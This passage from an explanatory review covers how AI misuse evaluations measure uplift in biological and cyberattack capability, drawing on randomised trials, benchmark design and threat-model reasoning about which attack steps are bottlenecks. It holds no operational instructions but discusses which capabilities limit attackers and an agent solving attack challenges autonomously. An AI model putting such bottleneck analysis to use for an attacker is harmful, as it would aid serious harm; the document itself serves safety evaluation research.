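# Grounding AI misuse evaluations in real-world tasks: benchmark items from uplift studies and the justification of difficulty

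## What do misuse evaluations measure, and what is uplift?

A misuse evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help a person deliberately cause serious harm. Most evaluations concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers run them before releasing a model. Governments run them too. The United Kingdom does so through its AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

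Developers have made written commitments that depend on the results of these evaluations. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) counted twelve developers that had published a frontier safety policy by April 2026. These policies set capability thresholds, which are the levels of a capability at which the developer treats a model as dangerous. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model from the public.

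*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. This intent separates misuse from other AI risks, such as accidents. The quantity of interest is therefore how much more a particular person could do with the model than without it, which depends on the person as much as on the model.

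Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with AI and what the same person can do with other resources, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions among leading organisations, and notes that OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. Uplift can also be negative. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) warned in its first published account of its methods that language models were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off.

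### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

The cheapest kind of misuse evaluation is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to a model and score without a human user taking part. An item is a single task or question together with its scoring rule. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 items on practical laboratory know-how, written by virologists with doctoral training. Benchmarks are fast and repeatable, so they are good at showing trends. The AI Safety Institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It described such tools as "broad but shallow" and used them to decide where to investigate further. The rise shows that newer models answer more microbiology questions correctly, but not whether a person could have found the same answers in a textbook, or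 whether lacking those answers was what held that person back.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model over an extended session. One success shows that the model can provide such help, which a benchmark of short questions may miss. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that these exercises usually stop once the harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it. Reports also rarely include what the same person could have done with a search engine. Experts also have skills that a malicious user may lack, such as noticing when an answer is wrong.

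In an early project, the UK's AI Safety Institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose experts split a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. They concluded that models might improve a novice's ability on a limited number of the tasks. No novices took part, and the institute acknowledged that the findings rested on expert judgement, with no measurement of people working without a model.

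An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift by comparing people who have AI access (the treatment group) with people who do not (the control group). Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so that skill and motivation balance out on average and any remaining difference in results is plausibly due to the AI. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies, 15 of which were randomised controlled trials, the design medicine uses to test new drugs.

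The control group still has resources other than the model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, the control group could use an ordinary internet search engine. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The specialists also rated the quality of the model's instruction. They judged it equal to an expert's or better in 19% of the sampled cases in biology and 69% in chemistry, with the radiological and nuclear domains in between. All four domains passed the researchers' bar for expert-level instruction. Yet access to the model improved the plans enough to count as material uplift only in the radiological domain, so an evaluator who looked at the model's output alone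 would have raised concerns about three domains where the study found no material uplift.

Uplift studies also have limits. A result applies to the model, tasks and kind of participant tested, and extending it to others requires further evidence. A small trial that finds no effect may have had too few participants to detect one. Nobody carried out the plans in the Amazon study, so the graders' estimates of success were forecasts.

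Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that a full study include three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Researchers can use the AI-alone condition to tell whether participants contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. An automated benchmark reproduces only the AI-alone condition, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

### Threat models and proxy tasks

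Interpreting results from any of these instruments requires a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what route. For their biological scenario, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but not to have completed a degree in the field, and they specified a fictional attacker working alone with $7,500. Changing these details may change the result, since an AI model that helps a beginner succeed may add nothing for a doctoral student.

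Published policies are often vaguer. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the twelve developers' policies. The start-up Magic referred to a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, but others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, and some described no actor at all.

Even with a sharp threat model, an evaluator cannot ask participants to build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Participants instead get a proxy task, a safe task used in place of a dangerous one on the assumption that performance on the two is correlated. For example, making a harmless protein can stand in for work with a dangerous one, and a simulated network can stand in for a real one. A written plan is also a proxy, but a fairly distant one, because it leaves out the tacit knowledge (practical know-how that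 people learn by doing and find hard to write down) that carrying out the plan may require. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that proxy tasks do not always predict what happens in real settings.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk of some harm in a world that contains the model, and marginal risk is the part that the model adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this distinction central to the debate over models whose weights anyone can download. Their biological example is a model that gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens. If the same information is already on the public internet, the model duplicates an existing risk. They also checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against a six-step framework, which begins with the threat and the risk that already exists, and found six of the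 analyses incomplete.

Uplift is how much using a model adds to a person's ability. Marginal risk depends on uplift, but also on how many people try and how well defences hold. To get from uplift to marginal risk, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate a baseline, the risk when nobody uses a language model. It then estimates how much risk the use of a model adds.

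Measured uplift depends on the baseline. A developer might prefer to compare a new model with those already on the market, because an attacker could use those anyway. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts this as one useful comparison but warns against relying on it alone. If 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and each new model raises that rate by three percentage points, the rate reaches 25% after five releases. Each developer could truthfully report an increase of only three points, even though the final rate is two and a half times the rate with the internet alone.

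The internet is also a changing baseline, because search engines now show AI-written answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, cautions that a control group may unintentionally get AI help this way. Participants can also open a commercial chatbot at home. Both tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups, so a study may understate what AI adds compared with no AI.

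### The uplift ratio and the difference in success rates

Researchers report uplift in two ways. Let *C* be the share of the control group that completes a task and *T* the share of the treatment group. The difference in success rates is *T* − *C*, in percentage points. The uplift ratio is performance with AI divided by performance without it, *T* / *C*, so a ratio of 1 means no change. The same difference in success rates can correspond to very different ratios, depending on *C*.

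| Control group | Treatment group | Difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 |
| 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | undefined |

In the first two rows, AI access adds the same number of successes, 100 for every 1,000 people who try, but the ratio is much larger in the first row because so few people could do the task without AI. The difference is more useful for estimating the number of capable attackers. The ratio better shows that a rare ability has become less rare, as in the third row, where successes increased fivefold.

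The choice can affect whether a result is judged worrying. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the measure's range, which is ten points on a scale from 0 to 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio, and offer 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. Leaving significance aside, the rises from 10% to 20% and from 40% to 50% pass the ten-point rule but fall well short of a ratio of 5. The rise from 2% to 10% reaches a ratio of 5 but fails the ten-point rule. The control group's success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. If 40% succeed without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5 even when everyone with AI succeeds, so no model could reach a threshold of 5 on that task.

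If the control group's success rate is zero, the ratio is undefined. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as infinite and interpret it as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made possible what was impossible before. This interpretation is sensible but unreliable in small studies. If 14% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of 20 would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Any such claim should therefore be reported with the group sizes.

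Ratios have another weakness when the outcome is a grade, because they depend on where the scale starts. If a plan improves from 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the ratio is 2. On a scale from 1 to 11, the same improvement runs from 3 to 5 and the ratio is about 1.67, though the difference is still two marks. The claim by Vaccaro and colleagues that ratios stay comparable across measures of any kind, including subjective quality scores, is therefore doubtful. A reader needs both the ratio and the difference, along with the control group's result.

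### The search for a cheaper test

Trials with people are slow and laborious. The Amazon study invited more than 7,000 people, registered over 2,000 and ended with 527. Each plan received four to six ratings. A trial in a working laboratory, such as the one that enrolled 153 novices in 2025, also needs bench space. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

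Models meanwhile change within weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues fear that if every new version had to wait for a new human study, evaluation would stall and policymakers would be acting on evidence about older models. A model may also change during a trial, when its developer updates it or adjusts its safety filters, making it unclear which system the result describes. Participants also get better at using AI from year to year, so a result can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

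Evaluators therefore want a cheap test to use in place of a trial between full trials, and some hope to predict uplift statistically from benchmark scores. Developers already rely on such substitutes. Shah and colleagues' approach ties each capability threshold to a measurable score on a set of test tasks. A low score supports the argument that the model lacks the ability to enable severe harm, but the strength of that argument depends on the quality of the tasks.

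Developers of a benchmark for this purpose have to justify three things. The first is its link to critical steps. The items should test abilities whose absence would stop or severely limit the actor in the threat model, rather than whatever is easiest to turn into a question. The second is its difficulty, because success on a trivial task isn't evidence of danger, and a model that fails a task harder than the real one may still be able to help with the real one. The third is how it accounts for the human user, who is missing from an automated benchmark but in practice has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one.

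## What have uplift studies found about where AI helps?

Early uplift studies in biology measured how well people could plan an attack on paper. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan a fictional attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students for *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but these gains were not statistically significant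 either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the evidence from such controlled studies as limited, with general-purpose models not clearly adding much to what people could already do with the internet.

These studies graded written plans, so they could not show where a person would get stuck carrying one out. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had novices work at a laboratory bench, but it included no more than ten of them.

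### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks.

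The five tasks together modelled viral reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in accurate pipetting. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing through several generations), molecular cloning (assembling DNA fragments into plasmids, which are small circular DNA molecules) and virus production (using cells to make a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself). The fifth was RNA quantification, measuring how much of a particular RNA molecule was in a sample. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody practised making a dangerous virus.

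For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The control group had search engines, videos, online textbooks and read-only access to forums. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including AI-written summaries in search results, so the control group's internet was closer to that of a few years ago than to today's. Four control participants later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

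The scientists who scored the work did not know which group it came from. Two coordinators, who took no part in the scoring, collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over. The researchers had also registered in advance that their main outcome was success in all three core tasks.

The trial was easier than the real task in some respects. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified the cloning. Novices starting from nothing would therefore probably succeed less often than either group did.

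### Results for whole tasks

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. The table gives the results for each task. The success rates come from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios and P values come from the paper.

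| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

The main result is weak evidence that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Success rates were far lower than the researchers had planned for, which left too few successes to compare. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

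Cell culture came closest to a clear difference, with 68.8% succeeding in the AI group and 55.3% in the control group. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only differences in favour of AI, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. Both choices make a significant result easier to reach.

Other measures support a real effect on cell culture. Participants with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Restricting the analysis to regular attenders partly undoes the random assignment, because access to AI could influence who keeps coming. But 64 people from each group met the attendance rule, so there is no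 obvious sign that it did.

To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model after the trial. The model estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, so that the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the others. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. The researchers then used the model to predict the effect on a "typical" reverse-genetics task that nobody in the trial had attempted. They estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

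The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, even though slightly fewer people in the AI group did so. The estimate is higher because the model also uses the AI group's better results on individual tasks. Combining results this way is reasonable when one or two people can reverse the outcome, but it depends on the tasks being similar enough that results on one help estimate the effect on another. The ratios are also not fully comparable across tasks, because the control group's success rates capped them at about 1.8 for cell culture and 15 for RNA quantification.

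The upper limit of 2.62 is probably the most useful number for policy, because it means a very large effect is unlikely for novices like these using these models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating 2.62 as a worst case.

### What step-level data add

Pass-or-fail scoring does not record how far participants got before failing a task. In molecular cloning, a participant who never ordered any materials and one who perfectly assembled one of the two required plasmids would both count as failures. If AI helped people get from the first point to the second, the success rate would not change.

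The researchers had planned for this by setting a milestone in each task. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached it in cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), cloning (28.6% against 23.7%) and RNA quantification (18.2% against 9.2%). In virus production the shares were nearly equal, at 13.0% with AI and 13.2% without. None of these differences was statistically significant.

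The milestones were flawed measures of progress. Most came late in a task, so they could not separate people who had made a good start from people who had done nothing. A milestone also measures partial progress only if people must pass it to complete the task, and in virus production they did not have to. The milestone and the final test measured different properties of the sample, so a participant could pass either one without the other. More of the AI group passed the whole task (18%) than reached the milestone (13%).

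Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting work and requesting materials to final success, and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of molecular cloning.

The AI group's 21 leads are closer to four pieces of evidence, one for each task, than to 21, because the steps in each task are cumulative. A person who completes step four is also counted as completing steps one to three. If more people in the AI group simply started a task, that lead could carry through to every later step.

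The statistical analysis avoids this by giving each participant one score per task, the furthest step reached, and estimating the odds that a participant with AI would get further than one without. For each task, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%. This method assumes that AI shifts the odds equally at every step, so it can hide a reversal like the one in cloning, where the AI group led until the end and then fell behind. About 22 people with AI and 18 without produced at least one nearly correct plasmid, but only 12 with AI and 14 without produced both plasmids without errors. With numbers this small, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

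Active Site explains the difference between the step-level and overall results by saying that the probability of completing all three core tasks is the product of the probabilities for each. This would be true if success at each task were independent of success at the others, but it was not. Virus production was open only to people who had succeeded at cell culture. Even allowing for that, multiplying the control group's success rates for cloning and virus production gives an expected total of fewer than two people in that group completing all three tasks, but five did. Apparently, the same capable people were succeeding at multiple tasks. Participants with higher scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture, whichever group they were in. An evaluator who multiplied the success rates for separate steps would have underestimated how many people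 could complete the whole workflow.

### Why single tasks are hard to compare

Random assignment guarantees a fair comparison only between the groups as wholes, because participants chose which tasks to work on and when. Someone who spent extra weeks on cloning had less time for RNA quantification, and access to AI may have influenced that choice. A group's success rate on a task therefore depends on how many people tried it and for how long, as well as how well the AI helped them, so the table is not a reliable ranking of where AI helps most.

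The tasks are also connected, because participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production. More people with AI passed cell culture, so more of them could attempt virus production, and they could start sooner. About 14 people in the AI group and nine in the control group succeeded at virus production, or roughly 26% and 21% of those who had passed cell culture. That is a much smaller relative gap than between the 18% and 12% in the table. But this comparison isn't fair either. If AI helped weaker participants pass cell culture, the people who reached virus production in the AI group would have been less skilled on average, and the comparison would understate the help they got.

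The researchers released the tasks at different times. RNA quantification only became available in the 23rd session, so participants had less than half the trial to attempt it, which may partly explain the low success rates. Participants also had newer models for work they did late in the trial, because GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

To compare individual steps, a trial would need to remove these connections, for example by giving everyone the same time for each task and letting people start a later task with materials someone else had prepared. Participants would then no longer be working through a whole project, so the trial would provide less evidence about whether they could finish one.

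### Which capabilities held the novices back

Over half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without AI, so it was not much of a barrier in this setting. Experts had expected it to be difficult because people usually need a mentor to learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye. Cloning and virus production stopped most people in both groups.

Transcripts of participants' conversations with the models suggest why AI helped with cell culture but not with cloning. Cell culture follows a standard procedure, and participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for it. Cloning also required them to analyse DNA sequences, choose the right fragments from a set and pick compatible reagents. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. As a result, participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control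 group, but they were no quicker to submit a correct one.

Participants therefore seem to have failed at cloning because they lacked the critical capability of making specific, correct choices. General knowledge of the procedure was not enough. An evaluation that asks a model to describe how cloning works would not measure that capability. The researchers inferred this explanation from transcripts and did not test it, for example by giving some participants a corrected list of materials. It fits the step-level results, where the AI group started more often but had slightly fewer successes.

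The largest difference between the groups was in a task that required many hand skills, and the models failed most clearly at analysing sequences, which is done on a computer. These results also complicate the common view that AI helps with knowledge while hand skills remain the barrier. The AI group did better at virus production, but the prerequisite could explain part of the difference.

### Why benchmarks suggested more

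Before the trial, benchmark results had led many people to expect a larger effect. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors recalls that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who predicted the trial's results overestimated the uplift.

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations, which could both be true. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know which details to mention, whether an answer is wrong or what to ask next. A high score on expert questions would then show that the model can help an expert, but would overstate how much it can help a novice.

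The second explanation is that participants did not use the models well. Getting a model to perform at its best, known as elicitation, is a skill, and four hours of training may not have been enough to teach it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model spot a problem. If this explanation is right, the benchmarks were measuring real capabilities, and people with more practice could have benefited more from the same models.

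If novices cannot recognise bad answers, a realistic benchmark item should present the vague question a novice would ask and penalise confident errors heavily. If they only lack practice with the models, the benchmark score reasonably forecasts what people will achieve once they have learned to use them. The trial cannot distinguish between these two explanations because every participant was a novice in both biology and laboratory use of AI.

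Physical work probably also accounts for part of the gap. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching a technique was more useful than reading about it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices worked entirely on computers, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much greater in digital analysis than in laboratory work. The cloning result is a reason for caution, because the models failed at digital analysis that novices needed for a real task. It may be easier for a model to answer a set question about a sequence than to help someone who does not yet know what to ask.

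### Cybersecurity trials

Cyberattacks involve no physical work, since the attacker's whole task takes place on computers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were either novices or people with some technical background. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had none. They worked on three simulated attack chains in the style of the "capture the flag" competitions that security professionals use for practice. Each chain was a series of challenges that led from a first question to either the discovery of a weakness or full control of the target.

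The results resembled those in biology. AI did not significantly increase how often participants completed whole attack chains, and almost nobody finished the two harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed were not statistically significant.

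The gain for novices was largest on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners enough basic skill or motivation to start but didn't improve their work on each later stage as much. In the Active Site trial, people with AI were also more likely to start tasks, and they ordered materials sooner. Neither trial shows that an early lead reliably turns into success at the end. Help with the first step changes little if a later step still stops nearly everyone, but it could matter a great deal once a newer model removes that obstacle.

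Safety measures affected this trial differently from the biology trial. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards, and a person with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

Results from competitions are less reliable but cover more people. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports figures from Hack The Box, which compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest of 36 challenges. Experienced teams did considerably better with AI, while less-skilled teams did worse. These figures call for caution because teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways, and because Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training. The finding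 is a reason to test people at several skill levels, but it is not good evidence of how much AI helped either group.

### How quickly the results went out of date

Developers have since replaced all the models in both trials with more capable ones, which can make a large difference. For the RAND paper *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (April 2026) gave the challenges from the cybersecurity trial to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs by itself. Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

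The researchers gave the tool simple instructions that required no knowledge of cybersecurity and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install the tool can now carry out attacks that were beyond novices in 2025. This is plausible but untested, since no novices took part. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. Nobody was defending the simulated systems, so the result may not apply to a network where someone would notice the attack.

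The move from chatbots to agents makes the earlier finding about bottlenecks less useful. With a chatbot, a novice has to understand each suggestion, type it in and interpret the result. An agent does all of this itself, so the steps that stopped people in the trial may no longer depend on the person. A cybersecurity benchmark built around what participants found difficult in 2025 would measure obstacles that have largely disappeared.

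In biology a person still has to do most of the physical work, so the same change would have a smaller effect. But the obstacle in molecular cloning was largely digital, and newer models may have reduced it. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems, released after the trial, that make fewer errors in analysing sequences. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine biology and software, the leading models match or exceed human experts. Its developers also had an OpenAI model write and run a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. The benchmark did not test novices, so none of this shows that they would now succeed at cloning, but it does mean that the trial's cloning result is the one most likely to have changed.

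An author writing for METR argues that the trial is still useful as a baseline. Before it, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do with the internet alone. Researchers can compare the results of future trials with the control group's if the tasks and participants are similar.

### Novices or experts?

Some critics argue that trials with novices study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may get dangerous help from a model well before novices can. Developers who wait for a novice to succeed in a trial before strengthening safeguards may therefore act too late. Several past attackers had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at an army laboratory. Someone with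 such training might need help with only one unfamiliar technique.

The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if able to. A population of 300 million would include 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would be expected to include 0.2. Experts would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose an equal risk. That is possible if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, so even a small absolute gain for novices could matter. The calculation assumes that intent to do harm is equally common in both groups, and nobody has good data on that.

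The evidence on who gains more from AI is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists with doctorates gained more than students, but the difference was not significant. In Hack The Box's figures, experienced teams gained more. In RAND's cybersecurity trial, novices gained more, though only on the easiest chain. One possible reason is that technical participants could already do much of that chain without AI, so it added less. If so, which group gains more will depend on the difficulty of the task, and a trial with a single task could give either result.

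The Active Site trial cannot settle whether experience in biology changes how much AI helps. The researchers found no sign that it changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. We therefore can't infer from participants with a few biology courses how AI would affect a working virologist, or even a biology graduate who has never worked with viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

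Experts are harder to study because they are expensive to recruit and differ greatly from one another, so a small trial could easily end up with stronger people in one group. A crossover design addresses this by comparing each expert with themselves: they do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. This requires two equally difficult tasks, and what an expert learns from the AI in the first may help with the second. A trial with about a hundred experts could instead rely on random assignment to balance the groups.

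Choosing the task is another problem. A novice trial can use an established procedure with a known correct result, but the most worrying use of AI by experts may be to develop something new, where success is hard to define and the research itself could be dangerous. METR's author thinks expert trials are feasible and wants researchers to start piloting them now. Active Site suggests recruiting doctoral students for future trials, which would keep the existing tasks and scoring.

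## How are benchmark items derived from a threat model and an uplift study?

Evaluators can choose the items in a misuse benchmark in two ways. They can reason from a threat model by describing the attacker, listing the steps the attacker would have to take, and asking experts which steps the attacker could not manage alone. Or they can watch participants attempt a similar but safe task and write items about the points where participants get stuck. Benchmark developers have mostly used the first method, and the second is still largely a proposal.

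### From a decision to a capability threshold

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written at Pattern Labs, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations, describes how a threat model leads to an evaluation. The evaluator starts with the decision the evaluation should inform, such as whether to release a model, then chooses a threat model and narrows it to a risk scenario by adding details such as the type of target and the time frame. From the scenario, the evaluator works out the critical capabilities and sets a threshold for each.

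In their example, someone must decide whether to allow a developer to deploy an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The decision covers one jurisdiction and the coming year, which rules out some scenarios. For example, a test about attacking nuclear plants is unnecessary in a jurisdiction that has none. The decision maker then narrows the threat to insiders, meaning software developers who work at the infrastructure they would attack.

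Focusing on insiders changes which capabilities are critical. An insider can already program and knows the system, so help with programming or understanding the system would add little. So would help with researching the target from outside, because the insider is probably already on its network. Gekker and colleagues choose lateral movement as the critical capability, which means moving from one computer on a network to others while still being able to run malicious code. They set the threshold at code that spreads through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. The evaluator can test this against the security products that the jurisdiction requires. If the attacker were an outsider, the benchmark would probably also need items on reconnaissance.

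Gekker and colleagues say that critical capabilities usually remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest parts of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. These call for different benchmark items. A single success may be enough to show that a model can remove a bottleneck. An item for scale would have to test whether the model can repeat the task cheaply against many targets.

Benchmarks built without this reasoning can test irrelevant skills. Several evaluations have used challenges from CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity competition, to measure dangerous capabilities. One CSAW challenge involves finding a path through a maze, which requires general computer science and has little to do with attacking computer systems.

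Other researchers have suggested ways to make the assumptions explicit. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and fixing these before the evaluation begins. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers sample wording for a developer's report. The sample describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and includes the assumption that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups. The developer can then give this barrier as its reason for testing laboratory troubleshooting.

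An assumption can be wrong even if it is written down. In the Pattern Labs example, nobody watched developers attempt an attack from inside, so experts are guessing that lateral movement would stop them and how reliable the malicious code must be before it is dangerous. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines still need experimental validation. Experts guessed wrong in the Active Site trial, where they expected cell culture to be difficult but over half of the control group managed it.

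### Evidence from real attacks

In cybersecurity, records of past attacks can replace some of this guesswork. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) analyses over 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, as well as databases of security incidents. It selects seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware, and divides each into stages from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

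They then looked for bottlenecks, using detailed timelines of past breaches and asking experts how much of the attackers' resources each stage had taken. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a step counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

Pattern Labs provided 50 unpublished challenges that tested skills relevant to these bottlenecks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them (22%). Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These separate rates are more useful to a defender than the overall rate because they show which part of an attack the model could help with.

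This method still relies on judgement. The researchers matched challenges from an existing library to the bottlenecks instead of writing new ones. The records show what attackers asked AI to do, but not whether they would have failed without it. Cost is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because a slow step may be within anyone's ability and a quick one may be too hard for most people.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that the likelihood of success at each step could identify bottlenecks instead, and might work across more types of risk. In this methodology, experts estimate these likelihoods because there is little data on harm caused with AI. An uplift trial can measure them directly for the people and tasks it includes.

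### Benchmarks built from task chains

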